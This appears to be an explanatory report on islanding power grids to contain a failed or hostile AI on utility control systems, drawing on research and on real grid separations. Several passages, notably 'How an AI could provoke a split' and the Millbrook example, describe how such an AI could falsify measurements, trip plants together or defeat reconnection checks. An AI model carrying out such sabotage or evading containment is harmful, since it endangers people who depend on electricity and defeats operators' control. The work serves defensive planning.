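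To keep the suspect section small, the program gives less weight to demand inside it. In the tests, each megawatt there counted as 0.75, on the assumption that customers had a 75 percent chance of keeping their supply. For the 24-bus grid, the cut that failed on voltage did not deliberately disconnect anyone, so its expected loss was a quarter of the 341 megawatts of demand on the suspect side, or 85 megawatts. The expected loss rose to 171 megawatts once the program took voltage into account, then fell to 96 when the program could also switch off the device that was absorbing reactive power.

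The researchers repeated this on standard grids of 9 to 300 buses, isolating each bus in turn, and found good solutions within 30 seconds. In 20 percent of cases, an earlier, simpler model that ignored voltage had produced islands that could not run within normal limits, but the new model produced none. The calculations covered only the steady state, and the researchers left detailed simulation of the swings during separation to future work.

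If an AI fails, the operator could list every substation it can command as suspect, but it is difficult to know which ones to list. Trodden and colleagues mention incomplete or inconsistent measurements as one reason to suspect a region, but do not specify what evidence should trigger a split. An AI on the control servers could keep its own region's measurements consistent and falsify those from another region.

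*Controlled Islanding and Reconnection with Stability Guarantees via Submodular Optimization* (Cheng and Clark, 2026) extends islanding to include reconnection. Its program encloses the faulty part of a network in an unstable island and forms stable islands from the rest. Once the stable islands have settled, it reconnects some of them to each other but never to the unstable one. An operator trying to contain an AI would want much the same sequence, because healthy regions could support each other again while the suspect one stayed separate.

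The tests used simplified linear networks, which are very different from a real grid. The method also sorts islands by whether their physical behaviour will stabilise. A substation that an AI controls may behave normally until the AI acts on it, so the program would count it as stable and might reconnect it.

### An adversary who has read the plan

An AI might adapt to the operator's plan, unlike a storm. In *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Controlled Islanding in the Presence of Adversaries*, Niu, Sahabandu and colleagues (2021) model islanding as a two-player game. The operator commits to a strategy first. The adversary sees it, takes over a limited number of substations and opens lines connected to them, aiming to disrupt as much power flow as possible.

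The operator defends the grid by choosing at random between several cuts. The adversary knows the probabilities but not which cut the operator will choose. In one case on the 39-bus grid, with eight substations compromised, the operator used one cut 27 percent of the time and another 73 percent.

Across grids of 9 to 118 buses, this approach did better than a plan that ignored the adversary in about 44 percent of the attack cases and equally well in the rest. On average, it reduced disrupted flow by 12.27 megawatts. Disrupted flow is power that had to take another route or stop, so the figure doesn't measure how many customers were disconnected. The slowest calculation took just under 63 seconds. The totals printed for the 39-bus example show about 180 megawatts more disruption with the new method, which contradicts the paper's claim of 180 megawatts less.

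The benefit is therefore small and somewhat uncertain. Random choice also depends on the adversary not seeing the result of the draw, and an AI on the control servers could watch the operator enter it. The model also assumes that the operator has a perfect view of the grid. Both assumptions are more plausible if the AI is outside the utility. Even then, the program minimises disruption without requiring the compromised substations to end up on the same side of the cut.

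### Why the cheapest cut may not contain the AI

An invented example shows how much that rule can matter. An AI has taken over the control servers of a western utility whose plants generate 1,000 megawatts. Most of the utility's customers are in the west and use 1,050 megawatts. The utility also owns a substation called Millbrook, which supplies another 250 megawatts of demand, but its strongest lines run to the neighbouring eastern grid.

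| | Cheapest cut | Cut that encloses the AI's substations |
|---|---|---|
| Millbrook joins | The eastern island | The western island |
| Generation in the west | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Demand in the west | 1,050 MW | 1,300 MW |
| Load to shed | 50 MW | 300 MW |
| Eastern demand the AI can still switch | 250 MW | None |

A program that minimises load shedding would choose the first cut because it keeps more customers supplied. This cut also follows the strong electrical connections, so it would probably score well on coherence. But it leaves Millbrook on the healthy side while the western servers still control its breakers. If the eastern island stores 15,000 MW·s, suddenly disconnecting Millbrook's customers would make its frequency rise at about 0.42 hertz per second. The AI could then wait for the eastern plants to reduce their output and reconnect the customers, pushing the frequency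 down.

The second cut prevents this, but another 250 megawatts of supply are lost and the east has to reduce its generation by 300 megawatts instead of 50. An operator trying to save a grid after a storm would have no reason to accept either. A cut chosen to contain an AI can therefore differ from one chosen for stability, and if a utility has prepared only cuts for stability, its islands may leave the AI's substations on both sides.

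The operator could also remove Millbrook from the AI's control by having technicians disconnect its control link and run the substation by hand. The cut that leaves less electricity undelivered would then contain the AI as well, but the technicians might need two hours to get there. The operator could keep Millbrook inside the wider boundary until they had taken over, then transfer it to the eastern grid. This would limit the electricity left undelivered because of the wider boundary to about 500 megawatt-hours.

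Islanding would not usefully contain some failures. In the vendor-wide case, copies of the AI might control a few substations at each of twenty utilities. Enclosing them all would take either one island covering most of the grid or dozens of small ones, many without a generator able to set the frequency. The available crews would then do better to disconnect the control links at those substations and operate the substations by hand.

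*A Spectral Representation of Power Systems* (Zocca, Liang and colleagues, 2021) calls islanding "a rather extreme response" to large cascades and proposes a less drastic option, which is to open some lines temporarily so that the grid consists of blocks joined by single lines. In the paper's simplified model of power flow, a line failure that leaves its own block connected does not change the flows in any other block. Standard test grids mostly lack this structure because they have many parallel routes, which let overloads spread. However, the blocks remain part of one synchronous area, so an AI that tripped power plants in one block would still lower the frequency in all of them.

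## Planned separations of the Ukrainian and Baltic grids

Most islanding programs have run only in simulation, but operators have also deliberately disconnected whole national grids and kept them running. Ukraine and Moldova left the Russian-run synchronous area in February 2022, and Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left it three years later. All five countries wanted to join continental Europe's grid and first had to show that they could hold a steady 50 hertz alone. The two separations are the best evidence that a grid of this size can survive a deliberate disconnection. However, the operators chose when to disconnect and trusted their control systems, and an operator facing an AI failure might not be able to do either.

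### Ukraine and Moldova alone for three weeks

The original plan was a three-day test from 24 to 26 February. Moldpres' *Moldova's, Ukraine's power plants to operate in isolation this week* (2022) describes the steps. An area of western Ukraine around the Burshtyn power plant was already synchronised with the European grid, so operators would disconnect it from that grid and join it to the rest of Ukraine. They would also disconnect the lines to Belarus and Russia. Ukrenergo, the Ukrainian system operator, would then have power plants and blocks of demand gradually disconnected while engineers monitored frequency and voltage. The neighbouring operators had agreed to both the separation and the reconnection, and a second test was due in summer.

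On 22 February, shortly before the test, Ukraine was still importing power from Belarus, taking 20.4 million kilowatt-hours that day, according to Report's *Ukraine disconnects from Russian and Belarusian power grids*. Ukraine's own plants had to replace this supply, which averaged 850 megawatts over the day.

Scientific American's *How Ukraine Unplugged from Russia and Joined Europe's Power Grid* reports that Russia invaded about four hours after the test began. Ukraine had intended to rejoin the Russian and Belarusian grids on 27 February, but the energy minister signed an order the day before refusing to do so, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine Refuses Service from the Electrical Grid of Russia and Belarus* (2022). The three-day test became about three weeks of isolation, with no large grid to fall back on.

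In European Pravda's *Ukrenergo CEO* (2022), the hardest moment described by Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, Ukrenergo's chief executive, came when Russian troops captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant at night. Operators had to disconnect two nuclear units within 10 minutes, and the grid kept its frequency. An AI with access to several plants might cause a similar loss, but it could trip the units in the same second, whereas ten minutes gives reserves time to replace much of the first unit's output before the second disconnects.

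About 332,000 customers had partly or completely lost power by 28 February, according to *Kyiv seeks immediate connection to Western electricity grid* (2022), a POLITICO report reposted by Free Russia Forum. Prokip, in *Stability against All Odds*, puts the number at about a million people by the end of the third week. They lost power because shelling had damaged the equipment that supplied them. The grid as a whole stayed in balance, and most cities had no blackouts.

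Unusual circumstances also helped the grid. Prokip reports that demand fell by 30 to 35 percent as factories stopped, after an unusually warm winter. Suriya Jayanti, a former US diplomat quoted by Scientific American, attributes the grid's endurance to that drop. Coal was short, however, with 734,000 tons in stock, enough for 15 to 20 days, and the government ordered thermal plants to switch to gas in case the trains stopped. A utility that isolated itself because of an AI would probably face normal demand, so Ukraine's three weeks of isolation are weaker evidence of endurance than they appear.

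Isolation also limited Ukraine's use of some equipment. The Dniester pumped-storage plant, which pumps water uphill when power is plentiful and releases it through turbines later, could not run fully because of its possible effect on frequency, according to AmCham Ukraine's *Energy sector of Ukraine* (2022). Starting or stopping large pumps disturbs a small grid, so an island can lose the use of a flexible plant when it most needs one.

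The separation kept failures in Ukraine's grid from spreading to Russia's. IEEE Spectrum's *How Russia Sent Ukraine Racing Into the "Energy Eurozone"* points out that Russian forces could now attack Ukraine's grid without fear of causing blackouts in Russia. This left people in Ukraine more exposed to attacks.

### Joining Europe in an emergency

Ukrenergo asked for an emergency connection to continental Europe on 27 February, and Moldova's operator did the same a day later. Operators joined the grids on 16 March. They could move this fast because they had been preparing since 2017. Ukraine had not finished its upgrades, so European operators accepted some risk to their own systems. The connection let Ukraine import up to 2 gigawatts.

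*Initial analysis of the impact of the Ukrainian power grid synchronization* (Böttcher, Rydin Gorjão et al., 2022) compares Europe's grid frequency in the four weeks before and after the synchronization. Fluctuations were slightly larger afterward, and a slow oscillation between the eastern and western ends of the grid became a little stronger, its period shortening from about 7.8 to 6.9 seconds. Overall, the paper considers the enlarged grid as stable as before. This is encouraging evidence that ending a grid's isolation can be electrically safe, because even a grid under bombardment could join a much larger one without destabilizing it. The paper doesn't address whether the software on either side was safe to reconnect.

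### The Baltic states cut the lines in order

The Baltic governments declared in 2007 that they aimed to leave the Russian-run grid. Years of studies led to requirements for inertia and frequency control in 2018. Lithuania ran its grid alone in a test in December 2021. According to Kutjuns, the operators spent August 2024 to February 2025 training their staff and carrying out the measures required to connect to Europe. They had planned to switch at the end of 2025 but brought the date forward after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On the day of the separation, all three countries had their new frequency control systems in place, but other critical IT and infrastructure projects were about 70 percent complete.

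By that morning, Lithuania was using only one of its 11 lines to Belarus and three of its six to Kaliningrad, a Russian region between Lithuania and Poland (LRT, *Baltics disconnect from Russian power grid, start isolated operation*, 2025). The two sides had signed a protocol for the disconnection. The head of the Lithuanian operator Litgrid said the Russians called minutes beforehand to confirm they were ready and asked to start early (Balachuk and Krychkovska, *Lithuania and Latvia disconnected from Russian power grid, LRT says*, 2025). The times below come from Ukrainian News' *Three former Soviet republics, now Baltic states, officially disconnect*.

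| Time on 8 February 2025 | Lines the operators opened |
|---|---|
| About 6:40 | Lithuania to Kaliningrad |
| 7:30 | Lithuania to Belarus |
| 8:00 | Latvia to Russia |
| 9:09 | Estonia to Russia |

Lithuania's operators opened the Kaliningrad lines one at a time, 10 to 15 minutes apart, then waited about half an hour before opening the Belarusian line. This let them see how the grid responded to each step before they continued. When the last line opened, Baltic demand exceeded generation by only 4 megawatts, so the disconnection hardly disturbed the frequency.

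The operators had also planned how to limit further problems. In *A historic event is approaching*, Arvi Hamburg of the Estonian Academy of Sciences told Alvela that they would reduce the capacity of the largest supply sources by 400 megawatts, so that suddenly losing one would matter less. They would keep the alternating-current line to Poland on standby, and if the test seemed likely to fail, they would stop it and connect to Europe early.

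OSW's *Baltic de-risking* (2025) reports that nearly all the region's power plants were running during the test. Before the separation, NATO ENSEC COE, the alliance's energy security centre, estimated that the Baltic states could rely on 6.2 gigawatts of capacity at times of high demand, against a calculated peak demand of 5.2 gigawatts. Demand at the moment of separation was about 3.3 gigawatts.

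### Twenty-nine hours as an island

On Saturday the operators switched generators on and off to see how the frequency responded. A unit at Lithuania's Elektrėnai power plant then disconnected unexpectedly. According to *Frequency stability tests in the Baltic countries have been successful*, a statement by the Latvian operator AST, supply stayed stable and the unit later reconnected. This failure is better evidence than the planned tests because nobody had prepared for that particular loss.

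Switchgear Magazine's *Estonian, Latvian, and Lithuanian Power Systems Successfully Synchronised With Continental Europe* cites a log showing a frequency deviation of 0.4 hertz at noon. Even if the frequency fell by that amount, the drop was less than half of what usually triggers load shedding in continental Europe.

On Sunday the operators deliberately disturbed the voltage on the 330-kilovolt network to test the automatic controls. The three governments reported in the Council of the EU's *Successful synchronisation of the Baltic electricity systems* (2025) that voltages stayed within the planned range and customers noticed nothing. At 14:05 the operators joined the Baltic grid to continental Europe through Poland, almost 29 hours after the last Russian line was disconnected.

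While the Baltic states were an electrical island, their direct-current cables from Sweden and Finland stayed in service. On Saturday evening the states consumed about 3,400 megawatts and generated about 3,200, and the difference presumably came over these cables. Hamburg said that the Baltic states also depend on the cables for their fastest reserves. An operator containing an AI would gain a lot by keeping such links open, but computers control the converters at each end, so the operator would first have to make sure that the AI could not reach those computers.

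BB.LV's *How the Baltic States Survived the First Year After Disconnecting from BRELL* (2026) reports no significant supply problems in the first year. Latvia's own balancing batteries entered service only in autumn 2025, months after the separation. But the Baltic grid ran alone for little more than a day and spent the rest of that year connected to one of the largest synchronous areas in the world.

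### Kaliningrad on the other side of the cut

Kaliningrad has no border with the rest of Russia, so disconnecting the Lithuanian lines cut its grid off from the mainland, and it has run as an island ever since. Until 2005, the region had almost no power plants of its own. Russia then built up its capacity to about 2 gigawatts, double the region's demand, according to PISM's *Baltic States Synchronise Electricity Grids with the EU* (2025). OSW adds that operators had tested the region in isolation several times since 2019, most recently in September 2024.

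Containment requires the grids on both sides of a cut to survive, and Kaliningrad's seems to have done so. The Russian grid company Rosseti said that the Baltic separation had not affected the region's grid, according to Interfax's *Rosseti to invest 5 bln rubles in Kaliningrad region energy system* (2025). Rosseti had a strong incentive to say this, though a large blackout would have been hard to hide.

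Even with spare capacity, the region can still be vulnerable to the loss of one large generating unit. Its main power plant has two units of 490 megawatts each. If demand is roughly 1,000 megawatts, one unit at full output would supply about half of it, and the other plants would have to respond very quickly if that unit tripped. The operator can lower this risk by spreading generation across more plants, which may use more fuel.

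Kaliningrad's isolated grid also depended on fuel delivered through Lithuania. OSW reports that gas was the main fuel for the region's power plants and that about 2.5 billion cubic metres of gas reached the region through Lithuania in 2024. Russia had bought a floating terminal for liquefied gas as an alternative but often used the ship elsewhere. An electricity sector that disconnects from other grids can still fail if an AI disrupts the gas pipelines that supply it.

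### Data and markets followed their own timetable

The Baltic states ended their other ties with Russia years before they opened the power lines:

- In May 2022 they stopped importing Russian electricity altogether.
- In June 2022 their operators agreed to refuse Russian balancing services, according to Lithuania's Ministry of Energy's *Mr Kreivys* (2022).
- Around the start of 2023, Russia and Belarus stopped sending the grid data their contract required, as Litgrid's chief executive said in LRT's *BRELL contract already 'dead' due to non-compliance by Russia, Belarus* (2024).

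The grids shared a frequency for about two more years without this data. Moscow apparently still received some information from the Baltic side, since OSW writes that it lost its view of how the Baltic states manage their networks only when they synchronised with Europe.

Inside the island, three control centres managed the frequency together and relied on data links to share readings. The Baltic operators also set up a joint market for reserves that month, though European Interest reports that technical problems forced them to postpone buying one automatic type. They could continue with reserves that staff activate manually.

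In Ukraine, the energy ministry held briefing calls with the industry every two hours and replaced internal electricity trading with a fixed price. A fixed price would also help a utility isolating itself from an AI, because power plants can follow instructions by telephone without exchanging bids and prices. Trade with Europe could also be delayed. Ukraine's first electricity exports after the grids joined began on 30 June, more than three months later, according to the Ministry of Energy's *Ukraine's Power Network Integration with EU ENTSO-E*.

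Both separations tested an electrical cut while the operators' own data systems kept working, so neither shows how well a national grid would manage if its operators had to cut power lines and data links together.

### Which advantages an AI failure would remove

The last column of this table is an inference from how the separations worked.

| What helped | Ukraine and Moldova | Baltic states | AI failure without warning |
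|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Start date set in advance | Saturday morning, with demand well below its peak | Any hour, perhaps one the AI chooses |
| Flows between grids | Operators could replace imports first | Almost zero overall | Whatever the utilities are trading |
| Reserves | Nuclear, hydro and thermal plants, with falling demand | Nearly all plants running, six synchronous condensers, batteries and undersea cables | Everyday reserves |
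| Staff | Ready for a three-day test | Trained for this separation | Ready only if they practise regularly |
| Controls | Trusted | Trusted | Suspect if the AI is on the control servers |
| Neighbours | Agreed to the separation beforehand | Signed a protocol, even in Russia's case | Willing, but perhaps affected too |
| Way back | Refused the Russian grid after three days | Polish line on standby | Reconnecting may release the AI |

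A utility can secure some of these advantages in advance by installing synchronous condensers, which work at any hour, and having staff practise every year. Keeping flows low is harder, because utilities save money by trading power and would not give that up for an emergency that may never come. With a few hours' notice, the operator can reduce the flows before it opens the lines, as the Baltic operators did, but this would reveal the coming cut to an AI that could see the dispatch instructions.

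Losing trusted controls matters most when the operator hosts the AI. Turbines and load-shedding relays could still carry the island through the first seconds if their settings were intact. Staff would then have to direct the plants by telephone, using readings from instruments the AI could not alter. Ukraine's operators worked under worse physical danger than any other utility is likely to face, but they could trust the readings on their screens. Even that was not guaranteed, since hackers had used Ukrainian utilities' own control systems to cause blackouts in 2015 and 2016.

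In the cloud-hosted case, the operator would keep its staff, plants and control systems, and its main difficulty would be the lack of time to prepare. It might not need to island if it could cut the data links before the AI did any damage. In the vendor-wide case, the neighbours might need to separate at the same time, leaving fewer healthy grids to send power or reserves.

Litgrid has since announced an "energy islands model" that would let separate parts of Lithuania's grid run independently during major disruptions. This could make separation less dependent on a chosen date, if staff can form the islands without the main control servers and practise doing so under normal demand and trade.

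## Unplanned splits of interconnected grids

In their planned separation, the Baltic operators opened their lines one at a time and waited to see how the grid responded. When a grid splits by accident, protective relays open the lines within seconds, at any hour. Accidental splits are therefore a better guide than planned separations to an AI failure that comes without warning. However, every case below began with weather, equipment or human decisions, and none involved an AI.

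### How one lost line can split a grid

When a line goes out of service, its power shifts immediately onto the remaining lines. Under a rule called the N-1 criterion, operators keep flows low enough that losing any single line or power plant would not cause further failures.

Suppose four identical lines carry 2,000 megawatts from an eastern region to a western one, 500 on each, and a relay opens any line that carries more than 650. If one line fails, the other three carry 667 megawatts each. A relay opens a second line, which leaves 1,000 megawatts on each of the last two, and relays open those as well. If operators had held the total to 1,900 megawatts, the three remaining lines would have carried 633 each and stayed in service.

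Each lost line also weakens the tie that keeps distant generators in step. The power that flows between two regions depends on how far the voltage wave in one runs ahead of the wave in the other:

power = Pmax × sin(δ)

Here δ is the angle between the two waves, and Pmax is the most power that the lines between the regions could transfer. If each of the four lines has a maximum of 1,000 megawatts, sending 2,000 megawatts takes an angle of 30 degrees. With three lines it takes about 42 degrees, and with two it takes 90, where the sine peaks. With one line, no angle is enough. The eastern generators then receive more energy from their turbines than they can send out, so they speed up while the western ones slow down, which engineers call losing synchronism.

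Many relays detect a short circuit by a low voltage combined with a high current. Generators that have lost synchronism produce the same combination on the lines between them, so the relays open the remaining lines. This limits the damage, because generators that are out of step put great mechanical strain on each other.

### Germany, November 2006

*System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, the investigation by UCTE, then the association of continental Europe's grid operators, traces a three-way split of the grid to a shipyard's routine request. The shipyard wanted a double high-voltage line switched off so that a new ship could travel down the River Ems. E.ON Netz, which ran that part of the German grid, had planned the switch-off with its neighbours for 1 a.m. on 5 November. It then agreed to bring it forward to 10 p.m. on the 4th and told the neighbours only three hours ahead. Its staff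 judged from experience, without a calculation, that the grid would still meet the N-1 criterion.

E.ON's dispatchers switched the line off just before 21:40, and more than 600 megawatts moved onto another line, between Landesbergen and Wehrendorf. E.ON owned one end of that line and its neighbour RWE owned the other. E.ON's relay was set to trip at 3,000 amperes and RWE's at 2,100. E.ON said its dispatchers had been unaware of the lower figure, while RWE said it had given E.ON that figure.

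Between 22:05 and 22:07 the flow rose by another 100 megawatts, and at 22:08 RWE called E.ON to ask for urgent action. At 22:10 E.ON's dispatchers connected two busbars, the conductors that join lines inside a substation. They expected this to lower the current by about 80 amperes, but it raised the current by 67 amperes. RWE's relay opened the line at 22:10:13, and overloads spread through Germany, Austria, Hungary and Croatia. About 15 seconds later, the continental European grid had split into three areas.

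The western area, which stretched from Portugal to part of Croatia, lost 8,940 megawatts of imports, equal to about 5 percent of its generation. Its frequency fell to about 49 hertz in eight seconds. Relays there disconnected some 17,000 megawatts of demand, nearly twice the missing imports, because another 10,900 megawatts of generation had dropped out. Most of the lost units were small and on local networks, where the rules allowed them to disconnect after a smaller fall in frequency. They included 60 percent of the wind power running in the west. More than 15 million households lost power.

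The north-eastern area had the opposite problem, a surplus of more than 10,000 megawatts, and its frequency peaked at about 51.4 hertz. Wind farms producing about 6,200 megawatts tripped, which reduced the surplus, but a few minutes later they began to reconnect automatically and the frequency rose again. Their power pushed one Czech line to 140 percent of its limit, and UCTE describes a real danger of a further split. Polish and Czech plants had cut their output to bring the frequency down, which drew even more power across the border from Germany. To relieve the lines, operators raised output again in south-western Poland and adjusted transformers there, while in eastern Germany they started pumps and cut thermal generation. These measures held until the area rejoined the west a few minutes later. The south-eastern area was only about 770 megawatts short and did not need to disconnect any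 customers.

At first, many dispatchers did not know that the grid had split. Some local network companies reconnected customers without checking with their system operator. German operators tried seven times to rejoin the western and north-eastern areas before a connection held at 22:47. The south-eastern area rejoined two minutes later.

### Croatia, January 2021

The continental grid split again on 8 January 2021, this time into two areas. Balkan Green Energy News' *Breakdown of Continental Europe synchronous area started in Croatia* (2021) reports that the split began with a malfunction in the Ernestinovo substation and lasted from 14:05 to 15:08.

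In the north-west, the frequency fell to 49.74 hertz within about 15 seconds, according to *System separation in the Continental Europe Synchronous Area on 8 January 2021* (2021), a statement published by the Polish system operator PSE. Serbia Energy reported that the frequency in the south-east rose as high as 50.6 hertz before settling a little lower. The north-west had therefore been importing power from the south-east. The north-west's frequency stayed well above the load-shedding threshold of 49 hertz, and ENTSO-E (2021), the current association of European system operators, found no major impact on consumers.

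CEENERGYNEWS credits part of the better outcome in 2021 to lessons from 2006. UCTE had recommended a shared real-time display of the whole grid's condition, and by 2021 operators had one, the ENTSO-E Awareness System. Better coordination can explain only part of the difference, because the 2021 disturbance was also milder. The western frequency had fallen almost four times as far in 2006.

### South Australia, 2016 and 2020

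On the afternoon of 28 September 2016, South Australia was using 1,826 megawatts, of which 613 came from neighbouring Victoria. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO)'s final report, *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), describes how two tornadoes damaged three transmission lines and caused six voltage dips within two minutes. The wind farms kept operating through each dip, but eight of them had a protective setting that cut their output after a certain number of dips in quick succession. Nobody had told AEMO about this limit. In less than seven seconds, nine wind farms reduced output by a total of 456 megawatts.

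Power from Victoria replaced the lost output until a relay on the main link detected a loss of synchronism and disconnected it, about 0.7 seconds after the last wind farm had cut back. The state suddenly lost roughly 900 megawatts of imports, half its demand.

AEMO puts the energy stored in the running gas plants at about 3,000 megawatt-seconds. By the formula used earlier for the Baltic island, the frequency would have started to fall at roughly 7.5 hertz per second (50 × 900 / (2 × 3,000)), about fifty times the rate in western Europe in 2006. If a load-shedding relay and its breaker needed 0.3 seconds, the frequency would have dropped by more than 2 hertz before any customers were disconnected. All 850,000 customers lost power, and AEMO concluded that the collapse was inevitable once the link had opened.

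AEMO has since limited the flow on the link so that losing it would not by itself make the frequency change faster than 3 hertz per second. With the same stored energy, that would restrict imports over the link to 360 megawatts. AEMO also requires a minimum number of conventional generators to be running.

Weather separated South Australia from the rest of the grid again on 31 January 2020. A downburst, a violent rush of air from a storm, brought down steel towers on two 500-kilovolt lines in Victoria, according to the Australian Renewable Energy Agency's webinar summary *Keeping the lights on in a separation event*. Lindley's *Operation of South Australia as an electrical island* describes an island made up of the whole South Australian system and a small part of Victoria's. It ran for more than two weeks.

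The state's grid survived partly because of earlier preparation. WattClarity's *January 31 Followup* (2020) points to previous work on islanding, including a scheme that starts disconnecting generators when the frequency passes 51 hertz. It adds that planners would normally have considered the loss of both lines extremely improbable. The schemes had prepared the state for separation in general, which may be the most an operator can do against an AI failure whose details nobody can predict.

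### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 was the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). In the final report published by ENTSO-E (2026), an expert panel found many interacting causes, including oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, and rapid disconnections of generators in Spain.

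Generators disconnect to protect themselves when the voltage gets too high. When a plant that has been absorbing reactive power trips, that absorption is lost, and lightly loaded lines produce more reactive power, so the voltage rises further and the next plant trips. Each trip also removes real power, so more electricity flows across the border from France. When the alternating-current links to France opened, Spain and Portugal became an island that was already losing its power plants. Load shedding could not fix both problems, because disconnecting customers reduces the shortage of power but also unloads the lines, which can push the voltage higher.

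In the Iberian blackout, the first plants tripped at 12:32 and the cascade took about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Spain lost all 25,638 megawatts of its demand and Portugal all 5,900. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the UK Energy Research Centre, reports that nearly 60 million people were affected and rejects the popular explanation that the grid had too little inertia. Synchronous generators might have helped with voltage, but Iberia did not lack inertia itself, which South Australia badly needed in 2016.

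TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout* mentions only short disturbances in a small area of south-west France. The separation did not prevent the blackout in Iberia, but the rest of the continental grid stayed in service.

### Why some islands survived

| Split | Trigger | First trip to split | Power imbalance | Customers cut off | Time to reconnection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
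| Continental Europe, November 2006 | Line overloaded after planned switching | About 15 seconds | West: 8,940 MW short; north-east: over 10,000 MW surplus; south-east: about 770 MW short | Over 15 million households | 38 minutes |
| Continental Europe, January 2021 | Substation malfunction | Very short | North-west short, south-east in surplus | No major impact | About an hour |
| South Australia, September 2016 | Tornado damage, then wind farm settings | About 40 seconds from the first lasting line outage | About 900 MW short | 850,000, the whole state | Same evening, during the restart |
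| South Australia, January 2020 | Downburst felled towers | No cascade; losing the lines was the split | Small enough for the island to correct | No statewide blackout | Over two weeks |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | High voltage and plant disconnections | Within a cascade of about 90 seconds | Voltage failed first, then all supply | Nearly 60 million people | During the restart |

An imbalance matters mainly in proportion to the size of the island. Western Europe lost ten times as many megawatts in 2006 as South Australia did in 2016, but it had a hundred times the demand and far more spinning machinery, which gave the load-shedding relays several seconds to work. A large island can still fail. Almost all of Italy lost power after the country separated from its neighbours' grids on 28 September 2003, according to the *Report on the events of September 28th, 2003* (2004) by AEEG, the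 Italian energy regulator.

An island also depends on its generators staying connected through the initial disturbance. In 2006, the western area lost 10,900 megawatts of generation and survived only by disconnecting many more customers. A smaller island might not have had enough customers to disconnect in time. Owners can reduce this risk by changing their generators' settings, as several South Australian wind farms did soon after the 2016 blackout.

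The two recent separations of Iberia are the most useful comparison. ACER's *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022), from the EU agency for energy regulators, records that the peninsula separated from the rest of Europe for about an hour in July 2021. Some customers were disconnected, but the grid did not collapse. In 2025 it separated at the same border and did collapse. The condition of the grid when the links opened is a better explanation for the difference than the location of the split, which was the same both times. By the time the links opened in 2025, Spanish plants were already disconnecting and the voltage was out of control.

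An operator who waits for proof that an AI is tripping power plants may end up with an island like the one in 2025. Separating at the first suspicion puts the island in a better initial condition but causes more unnecessary separations.

### Relays cut where the stress is

The speed of automatic splitting is an advantage for containing an AI. Relays divided a continent's grid in 15 seconds, well before people could have coordinated a response. But relays respond to current, voltage and frequency, which do not show where a faulty controller is running.

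When the European grid split in 2006, the boundary between the western and north-eastern areas ran through E.ON's grid, leaving some of its substations on each side. The split also divided the networks of Austria, Hungary and Croatia. If an AI on E.ON's control servers had caused the split, it would still have controlled breakers in both areas, so the split would not have confined it. In 2020 the island that formed around South Australia included part of Victoria because of where the transmission towers fell.

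A split can also interrupt supply far away. The fall in frequency in 2006 opened the link between Spain and Morocco. Morocco had to disconnect more than 300 megawatts of demand, and Tunisia lost another 31 megawatts in the surge that followed. AEMO's *Queensland and South Australia system separation on 25 August 2018* (2019) describes how the link between Queensland and New South Wales failed, followed by the link between South Australia and Victoria at the opposite end of the eastern Australian grid. Industrial customers in Victoria, New South Wales and Tasmania lost supply.

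Some harmful actions would not trigger a split. An AI that switched off a town's supply or slowly drained a reservoir would cause too little electrical stress for any relay on the tie lines to act.

Even a split in the right place might not last. E.ON's devices for rejoining the areas checked that their frequencies differed by no more than 0.5 hertz and that their voltages and angles were close enough. An island with an AI inside could pass all those checks. Operators in 2006 also began preparing to reconnect as soon as they realised the grid had split, mostly without consulting each other, because they normally try to repair an unplanned split. A utility that wanted to stay separate would have to tell its neighbours within minutes and lock its tie-line breakers open by hand.

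### How an AI could provoke a split

Staff with normal access started the 2006 split by sending ordinary commands to working equipment. An AI on the same control servers could have sent them too. E.ON had switched off the same line for the shipyard several times in earlier years without causing a blackout, but in 2006 the flows from east to west were unusually heavy and other equipment was out for maintenance. The dispatchers did not recognise the danger. An AI could use the utility's own energy management system to watch for similar conditions.

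An AI that controls generation or demand could cause a similar result without acting directly on a transmission line. In South Australia, a loss of 456 megawatts in under seven seconds overloaded the link to Victoria. An AI with access to several wind farms might cut their output just as fast, or switch on many large customers at once. Either action could also trigger relays installed to form islands automatically.

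The N-1 criterion gives limited protection here because AEMO normally treats the simultaneous loss of several power plants as too unlikely to plan for. The South Australian wind farms had different owners and locations, but they failed together because they shared a type of setting. Copies of one supplier's AI could also fail together in the vendor-wide case.

Five days after the blackout, AEMO began treating the simultaneous loss of several wind farms as a realistic event and restricted their output until their owners had changed the settings. A system operator could take a similar precaution by treating all the plants that one AI can command as a single power plant, and holding enough reserve and spare line capacity to withstand losing them all at once. It would need to know which plants use the same AI, much as AEMO needed to know about the wind farms' settings before the storm.

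## Restarting a grid without outside power

When an island collapses, as South Australia did in 2016, its operators have to restart it. Neighbouring grids can normally help by sending power over the tie lines. If operators have disconnected their grid to contain an AI, they don't have that help and depend on black start, which means restarting a dead grid from generators that need no outside power.

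FERC, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, notes that most large power plants need electricity to start. A coal plant, for example, has to run pumps, fans and fuel mills before its turbine can turn, and its generator's electromagnets need current before the generator can produce a voltage. A hydroelectric plant needs much less electricity, because a battery and a small diesel generator can open its gates and magnetise the generator, and the water then turns the turbine. Some gas turbines can also start from a diesel engine or a battery.

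FERC and NERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023) also counts units designed to stay energised after losing the grid. These units keep supplying their own equipment until someone reconnects them. NERC sets reliability standards for the North American grid.

### From one generator to a whole grid

Suppose the first unit is a 100-megawatt hydro plant. Crews open the breakers around it so that it doesn't have to supply an entire city at once. Plant staff then start the unit and set it to hold the frequency by itself.

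The operator next energises a cranking path, a route of lines and transformers to a larger power station. It does this one section at a time because an unloaded high-voltage line produces reactive power, and a small generator can absorb only so much of it before the voltage climbs too high. When power reaches the larger station, its staff can start the pumps and fans, but the station may still take hours to generate electricity. Shortly before the Iberian blackout of 2025, while the grid was still working, the Spanish operator called up an extra unit that needed an hour and a half to start.

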